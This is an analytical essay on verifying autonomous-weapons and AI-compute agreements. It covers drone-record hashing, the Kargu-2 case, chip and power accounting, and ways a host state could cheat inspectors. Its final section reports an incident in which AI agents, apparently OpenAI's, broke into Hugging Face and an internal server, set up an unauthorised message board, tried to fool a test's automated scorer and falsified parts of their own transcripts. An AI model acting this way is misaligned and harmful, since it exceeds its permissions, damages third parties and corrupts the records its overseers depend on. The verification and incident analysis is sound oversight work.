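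The drone's box might also record a launch but contain no hash from the control station. This would be expected after an autonomous attack, but it could also happen if A jammed the radio link in the second after the missile left. Sending the hash with the order to fire would remove most of this ambiguity. The control station can compute the hash while it is recording, so this would delay the order only slightly.

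Finally, the drone's box might record the launch at 14:02:29, two seconds before the order. The order would have come too late to cause the launch, unless the two clocks were out of sync. An ordinary quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million drifts 1.7 seconds a day. Inspectors would have to know how far apart the clocks were that afternoon, and B could not rely on satellite navigation for the correct time if A was jamming it.

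A thief who stole the inspectors' database could learn from the times how often each control station had fired and when, so a host at war might refuse to release them until the information was out of date. Gubrud and Altmann write that the thief would get no useful intelligence, "only strings of gibberish", but that is fully true only of the hashes.

### Hard cases

B could still commit to a record that was false from the start. For example, a program could choose the targets and send the orders while an actor sat at the controls, and the glass box would hash the video of the actor like any other. In 2013, staging this for every attack would have required a studio and a cast. A video generator could now replace most of that, although the hands in the video would have to move at the right second and the scene on the screen would have to match the drone's own data.

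The identity codes do not prove who ordered an attack. A commander's key shows only that somebody inserted it, and the commander may have left it in the machine, where someone else could use it. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is "difficult". The codes do make some lies harder to sustain. If records from two control stations 500 kilometres apart show the same operator ordering attacks ten minutes apart, at least one record is false. Inspectors could also interview the operators, and a large programme of staged recordings would require many soldiers to keep it secret.

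B would not need an actor if it had an operator who approved everything. Suppose a program proposes targets and a sergeant approves each one within two seconds. Every record is authentic, and a person did order every attack. Whether B complied depends on how the treaty defines human control. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. They would also require the operator to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it.

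An inspector could also look at refusals. If 1% of the program's proposals were visibly wrong and the sergeant was paying attention, the chance that he would approve 400 in a row would be about 2%. But the proposed scheme records only attacks, so the control station would also have to commit to records of refusals. Even then, a sergeant could fake attention by rejecting one proposal in a hundred at random.

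Unregistered weapons pose a more basic problem because they have no glass box to read. The scheme would require hosts to register every remotely operated weapon. If A finds a crater and B has no hash for that time, B either used an unregistered weapon or did not carry out the attack. But in a large war, there will nearly always be a hash for that time. At 3,000 drone attacks a day, about four would fall within a minute of any given explosion, and inspectors would have to open all four records because the hashes do not reveal locations. Gubrud and Altmann expect that militarily potent autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. That seems plausible for swarms built to attack major weapon systems, but less so for a small drone with new software.

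Many drones now destroy themselves and anything they carry when they hit the target. For these, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the control station compute and store both hashes. This preserves the data but loses much of the benefit of having two boxes, because both hashes come from one place under the host's control. Jamming also tends to cut the link as the drone approaches its target. If a person selects a tank and the drone's computer then steers without human control for the last five seconds, the record ends with the human decision and would not show it if the drone turned towards a bus.

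### How much the scheme can achieve

Altmann writes that researchers still need to systematically study ways of cheating and how to counter them, and that someone still has to devise rules for self-destructing weapons. He also calls for simulations, followed by hardware tests with the cooperation of states. Yet he concludes that the scheme can check compliance with "an adequate degree of certainty". That seems right for records altered after the attack, but it is premature for a host that plans its deception beforehand, since nobody has yet tried to defeat a working version and reported how hard it was.

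The delay is another weakness. Mittelsteadt cites a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, that inspectors should detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator its benefit. Altmann would wait until the records no longer matter to the fighting, which could take months, though probably not much longer than a year. A host could use autonomous weapons to win a short war before anyone inspected the records. The scheme might still deter the host if it cared about the consequences after the war.

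Random checks would help deter violations, as they do when inspectors sample uranium cylinders. If 20 of a host's 1,000 attacks had records that would not survive examination, inspectors who requested the records of 100 attacks at random would have about an 88% chance of getting at least one of the 20. Skilfully staged records would still pass, however many the inspectors requested.

Honest hosts gain the most from committing to records in advance. If A falsely accuses B of an autonomous attack, B can respond with a record of the human order that it committed to before the accusation. The timestamp shows that B didn't invent the record in response. B could still have staged it beforehand, but would have had little reason to if a human really had ordered the attack.

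The additional equipment would also be cheap, according to Altmann, because armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks. Two rivals could adopt it before any treaty by giving their hashes to an intermediary they both trusted. This arrangement would suit an understanding like the one between the American and Chinese presidents on keeping humans involved in military decisions, although each side would have to believe that the other had put boxes on all its weapons.

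### What a recovered drone can show

Inspectors may have no records from the host. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that they should examine fallen drones and watch how the others behave. Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, partly because they lose so many. Inspectors can collect the wrecks without the host's permission, and each may contain flight logs, images and video.

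Several clues bear on whether a person was in control, but most have a second explanation.

| Clue | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone reacts faster than a person could | No operator ordered the attack | An operator had approved the target earlier |
| Hundreds of drones attack together | There were too few operators to control each one | The drones followed preset satellite-navigation routes |
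| The wreck has no means of receiving commands | Nobody controlled the drone after launch | A person chose fixed coordinates before launch |
| The wreck contains a specialised AI chip | The drone may have been able to choose targets | The chip only helped it follow a target an operator had chosen |
| The wreck contains no such chip | The drone could not choose targets | It ran a small recognition program on an ordinary processor |

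Kallenborn considers a missing AI chip strong evidence that a drone lacked autonomous capabilities, but finds the presence of a chip inconclusive. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of autonomous drones and 60% of remotely controlled ones have such a chip. Finding a chip then multiplies the odds that the drone was autonomous by only 1.65 (99% divided by 60%). Finding none multiplies the odds that it was remotely controlled by 40 (40% divided by 1%). A missing chip will become weaker evidence if ordinary processors become good enough at recognising targets.

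Behaviour is more informative if something unexpected happens. Drones on preset routes will keep flying towards a bridge after it has collapsed. If a hundred drones turn together towards a vehicle that has just left its hiding place, preset routes don't explain the turn. Inspectors would then have to consider whether a few operators could have redirected the whole group. Altmann would demand records under his own scheme based on the same kind of observation, such as suspiciously fast reactions or more separate groups than a realistic number of operators could control.

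Military drones are harder to examine than commercial ones because they may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and examiners may have no reference copy of the software. The enemy's soldiers often reach a wreck first, so custody is also a problem, as it was with the drone data that Russia gave American officials. Kallenborn therefore recommends combining evidence from wrecks with other evidence, such as intercepted orders and the host's military doctrine, and doesn't expect forensics to solve the problem alone.

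### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The dispute over the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone is a good test of these methods. As Kallenborn recounts, a UN report of March 2021 alleged that one had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the drone in this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. Three years after the report, Altmann still wrote only that early autonomous weapons "may" have been used in Libya in 2020.

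The quoted words do not establish whether the drone acted on its own. "Hunted down" suggests that it searched for its own targets, but an operator watching a video feed can also hunt people, and "remotely engaged" would naturally describe remote control.

A wreck could show that a Kargu-2 had been there, but its hardware would be much less useful for showing how it had attacked. If the drone could attack either autonomously or under human control, investigators would expect to find a receiver and an AI chip in both cases, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. A human operator could also pursue retreating soldiers in the way described. The best forensic evidence would be an intact log showing which mode the drone was in when it attacked, with a chain of custody from the battlefield. An intercepted order could also help.

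Under the glass-box scheme, the force that flew the drone would have had to produce a record of its operator selecting the soldiers as targets. A record that matched a hash from the day of the attack would have made Demir's denial much more credible. A missing record would have counted against the force only if a treaty had required it to keep one, and a force fighting a civil war might not have been party to any treaty. If the drone destroyed itself in the attack, the record would have had a gap in its last seconds.

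### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have not yet agreed to collect evidence of this kind. At their seventh review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the convention's group of governmental experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, Jurist reports. They postponed deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

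The convention works by consensus, so a few governments could block a mandate for binding negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. Israel was also among the opponents, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were at least open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had long called for binding rules (ICRC, 2026), said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

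Jurist's account of the conference does not mention verification, which had little part in the expert group's earlier work. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft from that December, contains no international inspections or shared records. It would require each state to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken humanitarian law, so states would investigate themselves. The group adopted a revised version in September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair said the agreed elements covered human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He did not list verification.

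Negotiators had also removed wording that would have helped an inspector. An earlier draft asked states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for their use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the deletion. Letting a host's own commanders trace an attack is far less than disclosing it to an inspector, but a host that keeps no usable record of the attack has nothing to commit to.

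At the September meeting, Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. If the final instrument adopts that position, an inspector could have a perfect record of the sergeant approving a target every two seconds but no common standard for calling it a violation. In 2024, Altmann found it striking that verifiability played so small a part in the debate, because governments in earlier arms control talks had sometimes used doubts about it as a pretext for opposing a treaty. Before their mandate ends in 2028, the experts could still add a duty to record attacks and deposit the hashes, but they too work by consensus.

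## Accounting for AI computing without trusting the operator's logs

Training a large AI system usually uses thousands of chips for months. Inspectors can count the chips, but they can't tell from the count what the chips computed. The data centre's logs would show this, but only if inspectors could trust the host that keeps them. Compute accounting checks those logs against quantities that are harder to falsify, such as the number of chips and the current flowing into them.

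Training means adjusting a model's weights by working through large amounts of data, and the size of a training run is the number of additions and multiplications it takes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict this number. The number is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is, but it can be monitored through the AI chips that training requires, which are specialised and take up a lot of space. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that electricity has too many other uses to be monitored for this purpose, and that data and algorithms take up almost no room.

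### One month's balance

Suppose State B has joined a treaty that forbids training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations. It declares one data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Inspectors would proceed in three steps:

1. Locate the chips and make sure that none of them leave.
2. Estimate how many operations the chips did in the period.
3. Require B to declare its work, and check that the work explains the estimate.

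For the second step, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula intended for audits of cloud companies. It multiplies a chip's top speed by the utilisation (the share of that speed the chip actually achieves), the seconds in use and the number of chips. At 40% utilisation over 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), B's chips did 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 operations, or about 1.04 × 10²⁵. This would exceed the cap if B spent the whole month on a single run.

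B declares several smaller jobs that add up to 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations. This leaves 0.14 × 10²⁵ unexplained, or 13% of the total. The remainder is too small for a forbidden run, but B could save a hidden run's progress and continue it the next month. At the same rate, the run would pass the cap in a little over seven months, so inspectors have to add up the remainders over time and across all of B's sites.

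B might also have hidden nothing. If its chips ran at 35% utilisation instead of 40%, the declared work would explain almost all the computing. If they ran at 50%, 0.4 × 10²⁵ operations would be unexplained, nearly three times the first estimate. Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the chips, the job and the programmers' skill. An inspector who assumes 50% to be safe will find 30% of the computing unexplained even at an honest site that runs at 35%.

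This kind of accounting also can't detect small jobs. An AI system that broke into State A's electricity grid might need very few chips. Even 100 chips running for eight hours would use about 0.01% of the month's chip-hours.

### Measuring the current

Inspectors could narrow the range of possible computing by measuring electrical power, since a busy chip draws more than an idle one. But power doesn't give an exact count of useful operations, because training programs often repeat a calculation when that is quicker than fetching the earlier result from memory. A host could understate its useful operations by exaggerating this repetition, so the treaty would need to limit how much repetition it may claim.

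*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. It also found that nobody had systematically tested whether programs that classify a chip's work still succeed when the host disguises that work.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether monitoring the current flowing to a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI systems, could reveal forbidden training, even when disguised. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current using a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a cable. He fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted activity, which was idling and inference (running a finished model to answer requests), and used it to flag current that differed. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording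 that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on each of B's 10,000 chips would together raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these, because a large training run would set off thousands of monitors at once.

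A more serious weakness is the recording of permitted work that the monitor uses for comparison. If the host secretly trains a model while the inspector makes that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without the host needing to forge any sensor data. The inspector would have to supervise the recording closely or make it on similar chips that the host had never controlled.

### Six layers of evidence

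Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for rules on large-scale computing. A host that wanted to cheat would have to defeat each layer in a different way.

| Layer | Evidence it supplies | What a host would have to forge |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed statements about what each chip ran | Valid signatures on false statements |
| Network taps | Records of data passing between machines | Declared jobs that would have produced the same traffic |
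| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings | Readings that fit the declared work, and results that inspectors can reproduce |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Nothing, but everyone who knows has to stay silent |
| Staff interviews | Answers to an inspector's questions | False accounts that agree with each other |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and hacked files | A false picture in channels the host may not know about |

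A complete verification layer has to establish that the host did the declared work, that the work was allowed, that the known chips did nothing else, and that there are no other chips. A host needs a gap in only one of these to cheat. If inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting cheating on the first three points but a 20% chance on the fourth, a sensible cheat would use secret chips and face only a 20% chance of being caught.

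The layers are also less independent if one party supplies several of them. A state whose companies made the chips, the taps and the sensors could in principle build the same deception into all three.

### Signed statements from chips

An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is and what software it runs. The chip holds a secret key. When it starts, a feature called secure boot checks that its basic software is an approved version, and that software can then use the key to sign statements. For example, it might sign a statement that a certain program and dataset produced a model with a certain hash. An information barrier doesn't stop a host from submitting a compliant model for testing and running a different one elsewhere. Attestation would help with this, because if the chips doing the work signed the hash of the model they ran, inspectors could compare it with the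 hash of the model they tested.

Some AI chips can also run a test inside a protected area, which hides the inspector's questions from the host and the model from the inspector. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined.

Researchers have produced false attestations from commercial chips. Under a treaty, the host might be a state that owns the chips, controls the building and has years to attack the chips, which would make it better equipped than most of these researchers. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies of this type. The maker can correct software flaws, but hardware flaws usually remain for the life of the chip.

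Several remedies could make a false attestation harder to produce or easier to detect:

- Chip makers can pay outside experts to attack a design before they sell it, and put the security functions in a separate, simpler part of the chip.
- Both sides can examine the published design, then take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer to see whether the factory followed it.
- Cameras and tamper-evident enclosures can reveal physical interference with chips in use.
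- Once someone finds a flaw, the maker can correct the software or revoke the keys, and inspectors can stop accepting statements from the affected chips.

If none of this is enough, the host has to replace the chips, which would cost $120 billion for four million chips at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate monitoring devices, which can be simpler than an AI chip and come from a supplier the inspector trusts. For now, an attestation is useful supporting evidence, but an inspector shouldn't rely on it alone when inspecting a state.

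### Taps and slow connections

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an inspector use network taps, which copy data as they pass along a cable, to capture, hash and timestamp all traffic in and out of a data centre. If asked later, the host must show that its declared work corresponds to the hashed traffic. As with the glass boxes proposed for armed drones, the host commits to a record before it knows what the inspector will ask about.

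Network taps at the edge of a building reveal little about what the chips inside exchange. Tapping the connections between individual chips would reveal much more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the connecting hardware. Inspectors also can't interpret encrypted traffic unless the host shares the key.

Inspectors could instead make forbidden training impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) suggests groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside it. If the outside link carried 100 megabits a second, sending text to 5,000 users at 200 characters a second each would use only 8 megabits a second. But groups training a model together would have to exchange corrections to its weights over that link. For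 a trillion weights at one byte each, a single exchange would take about 22 hours, and a training run needs many exchanges.

The host would then have to lay a hidden cable, which an inspector can look for, or find a way to train with less communication. Compressing the corrections a thousandfold would reduce the 22 hours to 80 seconds. Scher and Thiergart list progress in training across distant machines among the main difficulties for verification. Such progress would force inspectors to keep tightening the limit.

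### Staff who know

A large violation needs people to carry it out. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for the first Gemini models. Other people build the data centres, deliver the chips and repair the cooling. If 50 people know about a violation and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only ten know, it falls to 18%. AI systems that do more of the engineering would help a host keep the number of people who know small.

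The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists whistleblower protections among its tools. Protecting an employee from a state is difficult because the state may be watching her computer and her home. Baker and colleagues propose that the host regularly send all relevant staff to an office that the inspector has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit would not identify an informant.

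An employee may have useful information even if she doesn't know about any violation. At the office, she could read the parts of the host's declaration that concern her own work, on a screen that neither side's representatives can see. If the declaration lists 2,000 chips for a project that she knows used 6,000, she can report the difference without handing over any code. The host could still limit knowledge of a violation to a few loyal people and give everyone else a consistent story.

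Interviews can reveal a violation even when no one interviewed means to disclose it. Ten engineers who have agreed to describe a fake project also need to agree on when it crashed, who fixed it and what they tried next. An inspector who questions them separately can compare their answers with each other and with the logs.

Evidence from people can also be forged. A rival could pay an employee to invent a violation, or an employee could invent one to collect a reward. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for independently confirmed allegations. National intelligence has a similar weakness, because a third government may be unable to check what the accusing government's spies report. A report from an informant or a spy is therefore a good reason to inspect a site, but it is seldom enough for a public finding of a violation.

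### Repeating some of the work

Compute accounting depends on the declared work being real. B could use its chips for a forbidden run and claim that they were doing something harmless, with invented results. To catch this, inspectors can repeat part of the work:

1. During training, B regularly saves the model's weights and gives the inspectors a hash of each saved version. The work between two saved versions is one segment.
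2. After B has committed to the whole list, inspectors choose segments at random.
3. B supplies the starting weights, the data and the program for each chosen segment, and inspectors check them against the hashes.
4. The inspectors run the segment on trusted machines and compare the result with B's next saved version.

If 5% of the segments are false and inspectors check 60 at random, the chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 5%. Inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If a smaller share of the segments is false, they have to check more segments to have the same chance.

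| Share of segments that are false | Segments to repeat for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The work is manageable if the segments are short. If B divided its month into 10,000 equal segments, 60 of them would contain 0.6% of the declared operations. A hundred trusted chips of the same type could repeat those operations in about 16 days.

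The calculation assumes that an honest segment can be reproduced exactly, which ordinary AI computing doesn't guarantee. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can matter. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add millions of numbers in an order that can vary from one run to the next.

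If 1% of honest segments failed to match for this reason, an inspector who repeated 60 segments would accuse an honest host 45% of the time. For inference, Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible if the host uses whole-number arithmetic and records its random choices. For training, inspectors may have to accept small differences. In some experiments, honest differences were much smaller than those caused by cheating, but any tolerance could let a forger make small changes undetected.

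A second assumption is that the list of segments is complete. Inspectors can only choose segments from work that B has declared, and the missing 13% is not on the list. Repeating segments tests whether the declared work is real, but inspectors also need the estimate from chips and power to check whether any work is missing.

The sample may also miss a deception confined to one segment. B could join the records of two separate training runs and present them as one. Only the segment at the join would be false, and a sample of 60 segments from 10,000 would include it 0.6% of the time. Running a test that needs little compute on every segment works better here, because the weights would probably jump at the join.

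Exact results don't prove that B used as much computing as it claimed. B might declare the same job twice, or submit a program full of useless calculations that it had skipped in the real run. Inspectors would have to search for duplicates and examine the program. They could also require B to train on data in a random order that it did not choose, which makes it harder to construct false results in advance. This requirement doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences and may not have thought of every attack.

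Both sides also have to trust the machines that repeat the work. B would hand over its most valuable secrets, so it would want to control everything that leaves the room, perhaps letting out only the answer "match" or "no match". The inspectors would want to supply and guard the chips. Scher and Thiergart call such a shared facility "a tall order".

### How soon, and on whose terms

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the most optimistic of the main studies. It concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It expects that with serious effort they could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years.

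Scher and Thiergart reached a more mixed conclusion in November 2024. They wrote that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, and that giving people more access can often make up for missing technology. But most of the methods they examined needed years of research, and they considered a cap on training runs difficult to verify. One device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its activity, looked possible to design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips.

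Both estimates depend on governments making the effort, so they differ less than they seem to. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants for devices of that kind in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms more broadly in 2025. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy at the start of December 2026. He argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could resume operating.

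A treaty could also cap training instead of banning it. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checking that training stays below a cap from checking that chips run only permitted finished models. Checking a cap is arguably harder but lets some training continue, and Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into the inference-only approach. A ban on all training is easier for an inspector to check because any sign of training is a violation, as in Kimpson's experiment. Under a cap, the inspector also has to measure how much training took place.

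It is harder to assess whether the United States and China would accept any of this. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers dated 24 November 2026 (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers write that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing, and talks with officials and companies. They give no date by which the approaches would be ready. Their proposals for joint research could also help build trust, because each side would find it easier to rely on a device that its own engineers had helped to design and attack.

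People on each side partly agree on what should stay secret. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, favours tamper-evident records of what a model did and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about its weights or data. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* similarly recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims to check, and that they withhold weights, customer data and unrelated details. Managed access at chemical plants follows the same principle.

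Even if both countries agreed on verification methods, they would still have to agree on the terms of the deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A cap on each training run would bind both countries equally, at least on paper. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would be easier to verify, because inspectors wouldn't need to know what the chips were doing, but it would preserve the lead of whichever country had more.

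### Chips that nobody declared

B could train a forbidden model at a secret site while the logs at its declared data centre were accurate and all the accounts there balanced. The secret site would have no tap, sensor or list of segments.

If two million chips of B's type exist and just 1% are unaccounted for, 20,000 are missing. At the same speed and utilisation as before, they could do about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, twice the cap. Satellites might reveal them if they were all in one new building, but B could divide them among four ordinary-looking sites and train over the connections between them.

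Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves instead of searching for hidden data centres. Relatively few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors can start a register at the factory and follow each chip until it is destroyed. As in uranium accounting, the number of chips a factory has made should equal the total in use, in storage and destroyed. Inspectors would then try to locate a random sample of the registered chips.

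A host could try to hide missing chips by substituting broken ones or copying serial numbers. Inspectors would want identifying marks that are hard to copy, and could test a suspicious chip with a timed calculation that only a working chip could finish. They should also demand the remains of any chip the host says it has scrapped.

Sampling the register misses chips that were never on it, such as older chips and any that a state's own factories failed to report. Sales records, factory inspections and staff who handled deliveries could reveal part of a hidden stock. An agreement also has to define which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could break a limit with consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

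A more drastic proposal would make undeclared chips useless. Each chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed permission, which a secret site couldn't request without revealing itself. But whoever issued the permissions could disable a rival's computers by withholding them, so several parties would have to approve any refusal. The mechanism would also have to resist tampering by a state with the chip in its own laboratory, and chips already in use would have to be replaced or put in secure enclosures.

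Verification gets harder every year because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If that amount halved each year, then three years from now 2,500 hidden chips could do what takes 20,000 today. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any limit on computing can prevent a violation indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

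## Investigating an AI incident from the developer's records

The fullest record of what an AI system did on a particular night is usually its transcripts, which its developer holds. Chip counts and current readings may show that a host trained a large model, but not what the system did that night. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outside investigators read roughly 1,300 transcripts, including some that the agents had partly falsified.

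### How two companies discovered they had the same case

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intruder that had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had concluded that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but it did not know which model the system used.

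OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had done it. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents' activity during a cybersecurity test, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server, takes it offline and preserves its storage |
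| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents' activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face again |
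| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

If a government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its models had attacked Hugging Face, the company could have said no in good faith. Even an honest host's denial is weak evidence until the host has searched its own records.

Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found on 20 July, because its own investigators had discovered that the intruder had them. That match was not conclusive, because the agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet, where a second attacker could also have found them. But Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account on another company's service that the agents had used for storage. An unrelated attacker would have been very unlikely to leave all of these traces. OpenAI's admission was also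 strong evidence, because it damaged the company.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of how it did this. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they were using as a base, then compared the logged actions with its own platform's records. The agents controlled the outside machine, so its logs alone would have been weak evidence. Entries that matched the platform's records were much stronger evidence, although the agents had also broken into part of the platform.

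Hugging Face could establish from its own records which of its data the agents had reached, but it had to infer their motive, and concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. The outside investigators could read the agents' reasoning in OpenAI's records. METR reports that the agents had worked out within hours of starting to communicate how to produce the required answers, and that most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

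The finding about motive is less certain than the finding that the agents attacked. It relies partly on an AI model's classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand the scorer and roughly 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to inspect these classifications in detail and considered the two motives hard to tell apart.

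### Six days at OpenAI

Three people carried out the outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August, and spoke with nine researchers there. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

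OpenAI and the investigators agreed beforehand on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

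OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It let them quote 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained. The report's first page states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the report mention the gap, METR would have had to change that statement.

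On the first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. OpenAI's staff had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tested this selection against their copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the author of each among the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of them to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

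OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. A new sample of 100 messages indicated that agents in the enlarged collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts were missing small parts, so METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

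Inspectors could use this test on other hosts if they had a list that the host did not draw up for the inspection. But the test can't catch a host that deletes an agent's transcript and all its messages. OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages, and the investigators had no direct access to the systems that stored them. Hugging Face's records would be a better check on such deletions, because an agent that had attacked the company would probably have left traces there.

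The agents themselves might have edited the board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. METR saw agents try to delete messages and fail. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the copy, but couldn't rule it out.

### The falsified transcripts

The estimate that roughly 7% of transcripts had falsified parts comes from an automated search, which found 96. The search missed some cases that the investigators found in other ways, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying their records, so a report written after the first two visits would have left this out.

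The investigators noticed because the agents had left other evidence. The false entries they found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents had also discussed the work on the message board and in their reasoning, which the transcripts recorded. They showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning because they were trying to fool an automated scorer they expected to check only their actions. An agent that wanted to deceive a human investigator might have been more careful.

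METR looked for subtler falsification and found none. It argues that agents capable of erasing every sign of tampering would probably have left some less skilful attempts along the way. This argument is reasonable for the period METR examined but weaker for the following week, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems, because METR had no transcripts of that activity.

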